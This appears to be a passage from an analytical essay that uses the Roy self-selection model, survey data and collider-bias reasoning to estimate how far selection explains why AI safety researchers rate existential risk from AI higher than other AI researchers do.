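None of these surveys recorded what people could earn outside the safety field. The best available substitute is whether they work in industry or a university, since companies pay more. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to think the risks are overstated. The gap was 0.3 points on the five-point scale, about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI.

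Both results are weak evidence of a small negative correlation between the risk estimate and outside pay, which would slightly raise the field's average estimate. But a comparison between sectors gives no information about the few best-paid researchers at leading AI companies.

### Why people enter or stay out

The weights in the entry index are harder to measure than the traits. None of these researchers appear to have asked people why they entered safety work or turned it down. Studies of other scientists show that it is possible to put a price on a motive other than money. Biologists, for example, accepted roughly 20% less pay to be able to publish. The pay people would give up to help prevent a catastrophe could be much higher or lower.

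Some survey answers bear on whether people expect to achieve anything. AE Studio found that alignment researchers generally did not think current research was on track to solve the problem. At the Summit, respondents could choose up to three areas that most deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Many of these people had nevertheless chosen to work in the field.

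This does not show that people ignore their chances of success when choosing a career. Someone may expect the field to fail and still believe that their own work lowers the risk by a few millionths, which is all the product rule requires. People who thought the problem was hopeless may also have stayed out of the field, and AE Studio's survey could not have reached them.

Expectations about when human-level AI will arrive could also affect who enters the field, especially among people who mainly want to protect those now alive. Summit respondents who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only 0.25, and with 59 people the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. If many people enter because they think AI is coming soon, this link would indirectly raise the field's average risk estimate by a small amount.

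### The share who enter

The share of AI researchers who enter risk research depends on how many enter and how large the population they come from is, and both counts are uncertain. For the population, O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. This total includes social scientists who study AI and people who contributed to only one paper. A narrower population is the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts could contact who had published in six leading venues.

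Bounds on the size of the safety field are wide. It had at least the 125 or so alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's survey. For an upper bound, AI Impacts points out that only 10.3% of its survey respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, as nearly all safety researchers would have. The share of safety researchers among the respondents is presumably well below that.

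Suppose the safety field had 1,000 members, all from the reference population. They would be 0.6% of the broad group or 5% of the narrow one. With four equal, unrelated traits and the baseline spread, the field would average 30% using the broad group and 20% using the narrow one. The baseline share of 1% lies between 0.6% and 5% and is a reasonable guess. But both groups would leave out many people who work on AI policy, which would make either one the wrong reference population for much of the field.

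### A reference population that is changing its mind

Researchers' beliefs may have changed since the largest surveys. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

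The interviews show that some people who currently work at AI companies are seriously worried. Comparing these 20 people with the 3.4% of authors who named existential risk in 2024 doesn't show that opinion has changed greatly, because the interviewers chose a small, prominent group, some of whom may work on safety, and asked about a specific danger.

There is also good reason to expect estimates to rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. In the 2026 panel, the median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Experts who become convinced progress is rapid should therefore grow more worried, even if they read nothing by safety researchers.

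Comparing a 2026 safety survey with a 2023 general survey would exaggerate the average shift if the reference population's estimates rose between those dates. If its median had risen from 5% to 10%, for example, the gap between it and the Summit's 25% would be 1.1 in log-odds instead of 1.85, and the difference in survey dates would account for about 40% of the apparent selection effect.

### Known, guessed and unmeasured

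| Input | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk estimate in the reference population | Median of 5% in 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Known for 2023, may have risen |
| Average risk estimate in the safety field | Median of 25% among 59 Summit attendees in 2026 | Known for one group of leaders, for all causes of catastrophe |
| Spread of risk estimates | Standard deviation of about 2.4 in log-odds, from the 2023 median and mean | Rough calculation |
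| Share entering | 0.6% to 5%, if the field has 1,000 members | Guess |
| Link between risk estimate and comparative advantage | Correlation of 0.23 or less between concern and knowing a safety term (Field) | Guess, because knowledge is not talent |
| Link between risk estimate and long-term concern | Views and values of effective altruists (AE Studio) | Unmeasured |
| Link between risk estimate and outside pay | Small differences between industry and universities (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Unmeasured |
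| Weights in the entry index | Pay that other scientists give up for other benefits | Unmeasured for safety work |

None of these datasets covers all four traits for both people who entered the safety field and people who did not. Field's comes closest, since it covers both groups and includes beliefs about risk and a crude measure of knowledge, but it has nothing on pay or future generations and includes only about ten safety researchers. AE Studio surveyed far more safety researchers and has published its anonymised data, but its comparison group is effective altruists, most of whom may never have had the choice between a safety job and a job building AI.

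## What patterns should appear inside the field if several traits select its members?

People in the safety field disagree a great deal about the risk. At the Summit on Existential Security, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. The Roy model predicts how much the field's members should disagree and which of their traits should be correlated. Some of these predictions can distinguish between explanations that imply the same average estimate.

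### How selection changes spread and correlations

Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the traits in the reference population. It has each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere, so it is the same as R when every trait has a standard deviation of 1. If the traits are jointly normal and everyone above the threshold enters, the covariance matrix inside the field is

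Σ − δ(Σw)(Σw)′/(w′Σw), where δ = λ(λ − z).

Σw lists each trait's covariance with the entry index. Multiplying the list by itself, once as a column and once as a row, gives a table with an entry for every pair of traits. Selection lowers the covariance of two traits by δ times the product of their correlations with the index (if the traits are standardised). The same goes for a trait paired with itself, so the variance of the standardised risk estimate falls from 1 to

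1 − δρ².

Elwert and Segarra (2020), in *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection*, take the general formula from a 1965 paper by G. M. Tallis. *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density* (2012) describes a simple way to derive it, which is to work out how the cut-off changes the variable it applies to and then regress the other variables on that one. Here the cut-off applies to the entry index, t, and the risk estimate is ρt plus a remainder. Entrants are bunched just above the threshold, so the variance of t among them is only 1 − δ. The variance of the remainder is still 1 − ρ², so the variance of the risk estimate is ρ²(1 − δ) + (1 − ρ²) = 1 − δρ².

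If 1% enter, λ is 2.665 and z is 2.326, so δ is 2.665 × 0.339 = 0.90.

| Share entering | λ | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.93 |

δ is always between 0 and 1. Between a share of 10% and one of 0.1%, λ nearly doubles but δ hardly changes. Predictions about spread and correlations therefore depend much less than the average shift does on who counts as able to enter the field.

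### How much insiders should disagree

The table shows the predicted spread for four of the earlier examples, with the baseline standard deviation of 1.5 and 1% of people entering the field. The "middle half" is the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of people's estimates.

| What decides entry | ρ | Variance left | Middle half of entrants' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate alone | 1.00 | 10% | 67% to 78% |
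| Four traits with equal weights | 0.50 | 77% | 14% to 49% |
| The same, with risk estimate and long-term concern correlated at 0.4 | 0.64 | 63% | 23% to 60% |
| The other three traits, none on the risk estimate; same correlation of 0.4 | 0.23 | 95% | 5% to 26% |

In the reference population, the middle half runs from 2% to 13%.

The middle half of the Summit's answers ran from 14% to 50%, but safety researchers would nearly agree with each other if belief alone decided who entered the field. A wider spread of opinion outside the field would not explain this disagreement, because the standard deviation there would have to be about 4.3, which would put the field's average risk estimate above 99.9%.

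Careless answers could account for some of the disagreement. A researcher who says 50% to mean "no idea" adds to the measured spread without disagreeing much with colleagues. But it would take a lot of carelessness to turn a range of 67% to 78% into one of 14% to 50%, and carelessness would not explain why the typical answer is so much lower.

The spread cannot show whether belief affects entry directly, because it depends only on ρ.

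Selection can narrow opinion even when traits aren't exactly normally distributed. According to *Sharp bounds and testability of a Roy model of STEM major choices* (2017), Heckman and Honoré showed that self-selection reduces inequality within an occupation whenever skills have a log-concave distribution, one of a broad family of single-peaked curves that includes the normal curve.

The prediction can fail if researchers are split into two camps. Suppose 95% of researchers put the risk at 1% and the other 5% put it at 50%. If the worried camp makes up half of the safety field, the standard deviation of opinions is more than twice as large inside the field as outside it.

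### Why entrants' traits seem to trade off

Selection also creates correlations between traits that have nothing to do with each other. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits people who are good at academic work, good at sport, or both. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, a fifth are good at academic work, a fifth are good at sport, and the two talents are unrelated:

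| | Good at sport | Not good at sport |
|---|---|---|
| Good at academic work | 40 | 160 |
| Not good at academic work | 160 | 640 (rejected) |

Suppose a university admits every applicant who is good at sport or academic work and rejects the rest. Among all applicants, 20% of athletes and 20% of non-athletes are good at academic work. Among admitted students, the figure is still 20% for athletes but 100% for non-athletes, because non-athletes had to be good at academic work to get in. A lecturer who sees only the admitted students might wrongly conclude that sport harms academic ability.

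Joseph Berkson described the problem in 1946, using hospital patients, and it is often called Berkson's paradox. It is also called collider bias, because two causes (the talents) "collide" in one effect (admission to the field). Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn in *Collider scope* that an unrepresentative sample can distort the associations between variables, though researchers often expect it to distort only averages.

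Selection into the safety field works in much the same way. Someone in the field who is not especially worried must have other strong reasons to be there. In the example with four equal, unrelated traits, each trait has a variance of 0.77 inside the field, and each pair has a covariance of −0.90 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.23, which gives a correlation of −0.23 / 0.77, or about −0.29. The most worried insiders should therefore tend to be somewhat less suited to the work and somewhat less concerned about future generations than their colleagues, although no such pattern exists among researchers in general.

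Traits that are correlated outside the field may look unrelated inside it. If the risk estimate and long-term concern have a correlation of 0.4 outside, their correlation among entrants falls to 0.05 (a covariance of 0.03). An outside correlation of 0.35 would fall to zero, and a weaker one would turn negative.

### What surveys of insiders can and cannot supply

A survey of safety researchers that found no link between worry and concern for the future would therefore be weak evidence on whether the link exists in the reference population. With equal weights, a correlation of 0.05 among researchers implies a correlation of 0.4 in the reference population. If neither trait affected entry or was related to anything that did, the correlation would be the same in both groups.

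Correcting the distortion takes more information than such a survey contains. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* explains that one can calculate the size of collider bias from how strongly each variable affects selection, if the estimates of those effects are right and nothing else influences selection. Its example is a report that smokers were less likely to catch COVID-19. Selection into the sample could have produced that result even if smoking gave no protection. For the safety field, the effects on selection are the weights in the entry index, which nobody has measured.

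At the Summit, attendees who expected human-level AI sooner gave higher risk estimates, with a correlation of 0.25. If entry to the field depended on four equally weighted traits, including worry and expecting AI soon, and only those two were related, their correlation in the reference population would have to be nearly 0.6. If the expected date had no effect on entry and was related to no trait except worry, the correlation in the reference population would be much closer to 0.25.

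Collider bias may have hidden a correlation in the audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Outside such audiences, people who know more about AI risk tend to be more worried. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought more about the subject were more worried, and Field found a similar pattern for familiarity with safety research. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports no significant correlation between how much attendees had heard about the subject and how worried they were on arrival. Collider bias would weaken the correlation if people attended because they were worried or because they already followed the subject. The evidence is weak, though, because a true correlation of 0.2, about the size Field found, could easily have gone undetected among 89 people.

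By the end of the evening, people who had heard the most about AI risk gave lower estimates than the rest (a correlation of −0.25). Selection did not cause this change, because the same people answered both times. Newcomers had moved furthest towards the speaker's view. Of those who had previously heard only a little, 60% raised their estimate, compared with none of the ten self-described experts. A negative correlation among insiders can therefore also come from what happens after they join.

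### People who gave up more pay should be more worried

High outside pay keeps people out of the field, so anyone who entered despite it must have had strong reasons. If two safety researchers are equally suited to the work and equally concerned about the future, the one who gave up more pay should tend to have the higher risk estimate.

The product rule shows why. Elena, from the earlier example, expects to remove 10 millionths of the risk each year and values each one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe at $40,000. People like her enter only if their risk estimate times $400,000 exceeds the pay they give up. If their estimates are otherwise spread as in the baseline population, those who enter look like this:

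| Pay given up per year | Lowest estimate at which they enter | Average estimate of those who enter |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 15% | 29% |
| $120,000 | 30% | 46% |
| $240,000 | 60% | 72% |

Real differences should be smaller, because people also enter for reasons that surveys don't record. In the example with four equal traits and no unobserved reasons, if two groups of entrants have the same comparative advantage and long-term concern, but one has outside pay one standard deviation higher, its risk estimates are on average 0.70 standard deviations higher. If unobserved reasons account for half of the variance of the entry index, the gap falls to 0.17 standard deviations, which in the baseline case is the difference between estimates of 18% and 22%.

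Pay given up can correlate with risk estimates even if belief doesn't affect who enters, so it is important to compare people with equal concern for the future. Suppose nobody considers the risk when choosing a job, but people who care more about the future are more worried, as in the last row of the table on disagreement. Well-paid people need more concern than others to enter, so those who do will also be more worried, and pay given up will have a correlation of about 0.15 with the risk estimate. The correlation disappears among people with equal concern. If it remains in real data, belief itself probably affects who enters, which the field's average cannot show.

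People who enter the field may give up something other than money. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports that Tsimerman was very worried, but also that he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. He was therefore giving up less than it appeared, so his move alone is weaker evidence of extreme worry than it seems, and a person in his position could have made it with a lower risk estimate. Gowers, who was less worried, joined the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute, which required him to give up far less than a career.

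Another well-publicised case concerns pay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of the race to superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). He also gave up his stock options (Winnerman, 2026, *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*). The case fits the prediction but is only weak evidence for it, because people who leave quietly for a better-paid job don't make the news, and leaving an AI company is not the same as entering the safety field.

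The model also predicts that safety staff at non-profits will be more worried than equally able and altruistic safety staff at AI companies, who give up less pay. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of 44 people, offers faint support for this. One commenter noted that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, gave much higher estimates of the risk than the others. But the institute is known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, so it attracts people who already agree, whatever it pays.

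### A consistency check on the Summit survey

The average shift and the spread inside the field both depend on ρ, so if selection explains both, each should give the same estimate of ρ. Neither the Summit's organisers nor Grace and colleagues made this comparison, so the calculation here is new, and it is also rough.

The medians, 5% in the 2023 survey and 25% at the Summit, gave ρ = 1.23/2.67 = 0.46 at the baseline spread.

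The spread also gives an estimate of ρ. The quartiles at the Summit, 14% and 50%, are −1.82 and 0 in log-odds. The quartiles of a normal distribution are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation was 1.82/1.35 = 1.35. The variance was therefore (1.35/1.5)² = 81% of the baseline variance. Setting 1 − 0.90ρ² equal to 0.81 gives ρ = 0.46 again.

The match depends on the assumed spread of opinion outside the field:

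| Standard deviation outside | ρ from the medians | ρ from the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.87 |

With a standard deviation of 2, the attendees agree with each other more than selection alone would explain. Given the medians, the middle half of the answers should have run from about 9% to 54%. Something else would have to be narrowing their views, such as a guest list of like-minded people or discussion after they joined the field.

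The evidence favours the wider spreads. The middle half of the answers to the 2023 survey's most general question spanned 19 percentage points, so a quarter of respondents must have put the risk at 19% or more. With a median of 5%, this requires a standard deviation of at least 2.2. The earlier calculation from the survey's mean gave 2.4.

However, the Summit's spread also depends on how we measure it. A median of 25% and a mean of 34% imply a standard deviation of about 2.1, much more than the 1.35 from the middle half, because a cluster of attendees gave very high estimates. If we use the mean and median for both surveys, the standard deviation is 2.4 outside the field and 2.1 inside it. Selection alone predicts 2.3 inside, so there is little sign that anything else narrows people's views, and the exact agreement at 1.5 is probably a coincidence.

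The spread estimated from the middle half is also subject to sampling error, and with only 59 answers it could easily be off by 15%. If the outside standard deviation is 2, chance alone would produce a mismatch as large as the one in the table about 6% of the time. The two surveys also differ in their respondents, questions and dates.

Opinion outside the field may have moved since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how far risk estimates have risen. If the outside median had reached 10% by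 the time of the Summit, the medians would imply a ρ of 0.27 at the baseline spread, which would no longer match 0.46.

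## Which assumptions fail in practice, and which way does each failure push the result?

The formula for the average shift, ρλ, assumes that traits add up, that they follow the normal curve, that people choose between two occupations, that only the worker decides, and that beliefs stay as they were before entry. None of these assumptions is quite true, and their failures push the result in different directions. In the examples below, the shape of the distribution and employers' choices matter most. Most of the examples start with four equal, unrelated traits, 1% of the reference population entering the field, and an average risk estimate of 28% within it.

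### Belief may matter only to people who care

In the entry index, a high risk estimate can make up for low concern, but under the product rule no risk estimate, whether 1% or 90%, can make up for zero concern.

Many AI researchers seem to believe in the alignment problem without wanting to work on it. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues summarised the argument that advanced AI will do what people ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% thought this pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than those other problems. Some may have thought it too hard, so the answers don't show how many didn't care.

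If only a fifth of the reference population cares, a field of 1% has to draw 5% of those who do, so the selection intensity is lower. The table shows this for the case in which belief alone decides who enters among those who care:

| Share who care | Share of them who enter | Average shift | Field's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 2.67 | 74% |
| 50% | 2% | 2.42 | 67% |
| 20% | 5% | 2.06 | 54% |
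| 10% | 10% | 1.75 | 42% |

The effect is milder with four equal traits. If a fifth of people care, and the other three traits count equally among them, the field averages 24% instead of 28%.

The formula therefore overstates the shift, unless people who care are also more worried to begin with. In the third row, if their average risk estimate were half a standard deviation above everyone else's, the shift would be 2.42 instead of 2.06. The difference would have to be almost a full standard deviation for the shift to return to 2.67.

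### Risk estimates don't follow a normal curve

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares AI models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the most general question in the 2023 survey. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, but would have run from 0.4% to 38% under the baseline assumptions.

A wider normal curve would fit the top end. If 5% of people put the risk above 70%, the standard deviation is about 2.3 in log-odds, close to the earlier estimates of 2.2 and 2.4. No normal curve fits the bottom end, because an estimate of zero has log-odds of minus infinity.

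People who answer zero are unlikely to enter the field anyway, so they have little effect on who enters. But they make the population's average log-odds meaningless, because it depends on which small number the analyst substitutes for each zero. If 5% of people answer zero, recording them as one in a million instead of one in a thousand lowers the average log-odds by 0.35, enough to turn an average of 5% into 3.6%. Using medians avoids the problem.

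People also round their answers. In an experiment in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), about 55% of responses on a 100-point scale were multiples of five. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) points out that with such rounding, an answer of 5% could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. That range is about three-quarters of a baseline standard deviation. If everyone rounded to the nearest 5%, 32% of the baseline population would answer zero, compared with about 2% of a safety field averaging 28%. Rounding would then make the gap between the groups look larger than it is. In practice, plenty of people answer 1% or 2%, so the distortion should be smaller.

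Thick tails have a larger effect, in the other direction, because a small field can recruit from the extremes and thick tails put more people there. For example, a double-exponential curve has a sharper peak than a normal curve with the same standard deviation, but it puts 1.4% of people more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with 0.3% under the normal curve. If risk estimates followed this curve and the other three traits stayed normal, the average shift would rise from 1.33 to 1.85 and the field's average from 28% to 46%.

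The normal curve therefore probably understates the shift, but only if the extreme answers are sincere. Someone who typed 90% without much thought thickens the measured tail but is no more likely to change careers.

### There are more than two occupations

A machine-learning researcher can work on more capable models, join a company's safety team, move to a non-profit or a government, or leave AI altogether. A single number summarises the selection into each option when there are only two, but Kim explains that with more options, the bias generally depends on how the chosen option compares with each of the others.

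People on a company's safety team, for example, chose the company as well as the subject. In an earlier example, 10% of the reference population worked for companies racing to build the most capable models, and their average risk estimate was 2.3%. If 5% of these people moved to safety teams, and four equally weighted traits determined who moved, the average estimate on those teams would be about 10%. The two-occupation formula would greatly overstate the teams' estimates, and it would understate those of a non-profit whose staff had refused to work for such companies because they were so worried about the risk.

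Estimates of AI risk differ greatly by employer. In the 2021 survey of 44 people described in *existential risk from ai survey results*, respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their operators intended. The mean was 80% among staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 21% among OpenAI staff. Only five respondents said they worked at the institute, but leaving them out lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%.

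This failure can push the field's average up or down, because the average depends on how large each part of the field is and on what its members turned down. As company safety teams grow relative to non-profits, the average could fall even if nobody changes their mind.

### Employers choose too

In the model, everyone whose entry index is high enough gets in. Real applicants also have to persuade someone to take them.

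MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people with AI safety mentors in each round, gives an unusually detailed record of this step in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. For the summer 2026 round, 2,203 people applied, research groups put 189 of them (8.6%) on their ranked lists, and 126 received offers.

The application form asked people to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this score made a ranked list, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The correlation between the score and making a list was 0.139. Because so few people made a list, a correlation of this size means that those who did scored about 0.45 standard deviations above the average applicant.

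It is unclear how much of this is selection for agreement. Most of the difference arose before the research groups drew up their lists. At that stage, MATS used a composite score for research, technical and social skills to assess applicants to its largest track. It also gave less credit for research experience far from the groups' own subjects, so people who had already done safety research had an advantage. Among applicants who reached the last stage, the agreement score added little to the composite's predictions, and the improvement could be due to chance (MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*).

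Still, MATS does want a kind of agreement. It tells applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment", and in its cross-part analysis, MATS (2026) recommends keeping the agreement score as an effective screen that takes little effort. It also found that references from AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind.

A second filter adds to the shift that the applicants' own choices have already produced. Write 1 for the decision to apply and 2 for the employer's decision. The total is then approximately

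ρ₁λ₁ + ρ₂λ₂ × √(1 − δ₁ρ₁²),

where ρ₂ is the correlation, among applicants, between the risk estimate and the employer's ranking. The square root is there because applicants already differ less in their beliefs than the reference population does.

If four equal, unrelated traits lead 10% of the reference population to apply, the applicants are 0.88 standard deviations more worried than average. Employers then accept a tenth of them, so the field is again 1% of the population. Its average estimate depends on how the employers choose:

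| How employers choose | Average shift | Field's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| On a skill unrelated to the applicants' traits | 0.88 | 16% |
| On comparative advantage in safety work | 0.49 | 10% |
| With as much selection on the risk estimate as MATS's on its agreement score | 1.28 | 26% |

The third row uses the agreement score as a risk estimate. This assumption is questionable, because a person can rank AI risks in the standard order and still think all of them unlikely. If the assumption holds, the second filter adds 0.40 standard deviations.

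Choosing on comparative advantage lowers the average because of collider bias: the applicants best suited to the work needed the least worry to apply.

The formula's 28% assumes that only workers' own criteria determine who enters the field. It is too high if employers ignore belief, and too low only if employers' rankings of applicants correlate with the applicants' risk estimates at more than about 0.3. If employers select on skill and give only moderate weight to agreement, the field's researchers would therefore be less worried than the formula predicts.

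Funders add to the selection. A foundation that thought the risk negligible would have little reason to pay for a safety fellowship, so organisations whose leaders are worried are more likely to get money and to be hiring.

### Beliefs change after people join

New members of the field read more about AI risk and spend their days with people who are worried about it. A single evening can have some effect. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after about an hour of talk and discussion.

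The rise is 0.26 in log-odds. If joining the safety field had the same effect and it lasted, an average of 28% would become 33%. The real effect could be much larger, because a career lasts much longer than a one-evening event, or smaller, because people who join already know the main arguments. Some of the audience may also have felt they should give a higher number after listening to the speaker.

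Career interest could also raise safety researchers' risk estimates, because their work matters less if the risk is tiny. One commenter on the 2021 survey admitted that higher estimates made their work seem more important. Another had noticed that they gave unusually low probabilities when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. So researchers may understate their worry to outsiders, even if their work encourages them to worry.

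The arguments that newcomers read are selected as well. People who find the case for AI risk unconvincing usually work on something else, and few spend years working out what is wrong with it. The worried side therefore has more full-time advocates and better-rehearsed answers, whether or not it is right. A fair-minded newcomer could become more worried just by reading what is available.

When people's beliefs rise after they enter the field, the formula understates the gap between the field and the reference population. Working backwards from the observed gap then overstates selection. Taking the Summit's median of 25% at face value gave an index correlation of 0.46. If 0.26 log-odds of the gap arose after people joined, the correlation would be 0.40.

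Democrats and Republicans in the United States also tend to work in different places. *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* used the timing of job changes to test whether workplaces change people's politics. Workers without a party adopted the politics of their new workplace, but registered Democrats and Republicans did not, and the average effect was too small to explain how separated the parties were at work. In the Harvard audience, too, newcomers to the subject moved most. If the safety field is similar, years among worried colleagues will mostly affect people who arrive without a firm view, such as an engineer who joined for the technical problems.

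### People may prefer colleagues who agree with them

The same study found that the median Democrat or Republican would give up 3% of their annual pay for a similar job that suited their politics. A preference of that size was enough to produce about as much political separation as the data showed. When people have this preference, a field's appeal depends on who already works there, and the entry index leaves that out.

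Henry and Sidorov (2020), in *Occupational Segregation in a Roy Model with Composition Preferences*, added such preferences to the Roy model to study why so few women work in mathematics-heavy fields. Each person belongs to one of two groups and dislikes being in a small minority at work. Applied to beliefs about AI, a person enters the safety field when

W(S) − h(s_S) > W(O) − h(s_O).

s_S and s_O are the shares of people in each occupation who belong to the person's own group, and h is a penalty that falls as that share rises. W can include pay and every other advantage of a job.

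The penalty amplifies whatever difference already exists. Divide the reference population into a more worried half and a less worried half, and say that without the penalty 1.5% of the first and 0.5% of the second would enter. For one convenient choice of curves, Henry and Sidorov derive an exact solution. If both halves dislike being outnumbered equally, the shares who enter become

- more worried half: 1.5% + 1% × γ/(1 − 2γ)
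- less worried half: 0.5% − 1% × γ/(1 − 2γ)

The 1% is the original difference between the halves. The strength γ measures how much people mind being outnumbered, relative to how much they differ in the other advantages of entering. The last column below assumes that entrants have beliefs typical of their half.

| γ | More worried half entering | Less worried half entering | Share of the field from the more worried half | Field's average estimate |
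|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50% | 0.50% | 75% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 1.63% | 0.38% | 81% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 1.83% | 0.17% | 92% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 2.00% | 0% | 100% | 15% |

The field stays the same size at every strength of the preference, but at a strength of 0.25 the less worried half is no longer in it. A formula that omits this preference understates the shift.

When preferences are strong enough, an occupation's makeup can also depend on its history. Henry and Sidorov show that two groups with identical prospects and tastes can end up in different occupations, because an even split is unstable. Once a few members of one group leave, the rest have more reason to follow. For this reason alone, a safety field founded by very worried people could stay very worried, even if the same population might have produced a more mixed field with different founders. A small intervention, such as deliberately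 hiring a few sceptics, can sometimes make an occupation much more balanced.

The strength of this preference among AI researchers is unknown. If it were worth 3% of pay, as in American politics, it would be worth about $8,600 a year at the bottom of METR's advertised range. That is tiny compared with the pay gap between some safety jobs and jobs building AI, which is hundreds of thousands of dollars. But it could easily affect which of two similar safety jobs someone takes, which would help explain why estimates differ so much between safety organisations. It would also matter more if safety pay caught up with pay elsewhere, because people would then differ less in how much they gave up by entering safety work.

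### Worry and skill may both come from study

Much of this makes the field's high estimates of AI risk look like a product of who joins and whom they talk to. Safety researchers can reply that they studied the evidence first, and that studying it made them both worried and good at the work. Belief and skill would then be correlated because study caused both.

Some of the evidence fits. Field found that low concern was linked to unfamiliarity with safety research, and MATS applicants who ranked the risks in the standard order were more likely to pass a screen based largely on skill.

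A calculation that treats belief and skill as unrelated understates the shift if study increases both. If study has a correlation of 0.5 with both the risk estimate and comparative advantage, and nothing else links the two, their correlation with each other is 0.25. In the example with four equal traits, this raises the field's average estimate from 28% to 36%. But the extra eight percentage points come from recruiting people who know more, which is a reason to trust the field's estimate more, provided that what they studied was sound.

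Safety researchers' reports that studying the evidence raised their estimates of AI risk are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who study the subject and come away unworried have little reason to join the field. For example, 100 researchers might read the arguments carefully, with 50 becoming more worried and 50 becoming less worried by the same amount. If only the first 50 enter the field, every safety researcher can truthfully say that studying the evidence raised their estimate, although the average across all 100 did not change.

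## How could the model be estimated or refuted?

Each person is in one occupation at a time, so nobody can observe what a safety researcher would now believe about AI if they had taken another job, or how good a chip designer would have been at safety research. Economists have worked on this problem for decades, and their results help to distinguish the questions a survey of AI researchers could answer from those that would require a planned or natural experiment.

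### One occupation per person

Suppose a visitor to Roy's village sees Anna and Ben earn 90 and 60 from fishing, and Clara and David earn 40 and 35 from hunting. In the original table, Anna would have earned 50 from hunting and Ben 45, which made Anna the best hunter in the village. If hunting would have earned Anna only 20 and Ben 25, everyone would still make the same choice and earn the same income, but Anna would be the worst hunter. The visitor cannot tell the two villages apart. Economists say such a model is not identified, meaning that at least two versions of it produce the same data.

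Honore and Heckman proved that the solution depends on what one assumes about the distribution of skills. If the logarithms of the two skills are jointly normal, one survey of earnings is enough. French and Taber explain why. The model has five unknowns (the average and variance of each skill, and the covariance between them), and the survey provides seven figures: the share of people who fish, and the average, variance and lopsidedness of log earnings in each occupation. A normal curve is symmetrical, so any lopsidedness in fishers' log earnings must come from the absence of people who chose the other occupation, and the amount of it helps to show how people sorted themselves.

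Without an assumption about the shape of the skill distribution, researchers can't use the same survey to learn how the skills are related, because a model in which hunting and fishing skill are independent fits any pattern of earnings perfectly. This matters for AI safety because risk estimates don't follow a normal distribution, and nobody knows whether research skill does.

In Roy's original model, a person's choice of occupation reveals which of their two wages is higher. The choice reveals much less if people also weigh motives that nobody else observes. *Notes on Identification of the Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model* (Heckman, 2021) explains that the data then no longer directly give the covariance between the two skills, even if skills are normally distributed. The data can still show whether people in each occupation are better at it than the average person would be.

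Beliefs are easier to study than skills. Researchers have a risk estimate whichever job they hold, so a survey can include all of them. If the survey takes place before they choose a job, the average shift due to selection is the difference between the mean estimate of those who later enter AI risk research and that of the whole reference population, whatever the shape of the distribution.

### Changes that affect one occupation only

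Economists usually look for something that makes one occupation more or less attractive without affecting the other. French and Taber's example is the price of rabbits. When it falls, some hunters take up fishing, and their catches show how well those hunters can fish. If rabbits became worthless, everyone would fish, and the catches would show the fishing skill of the whole village.

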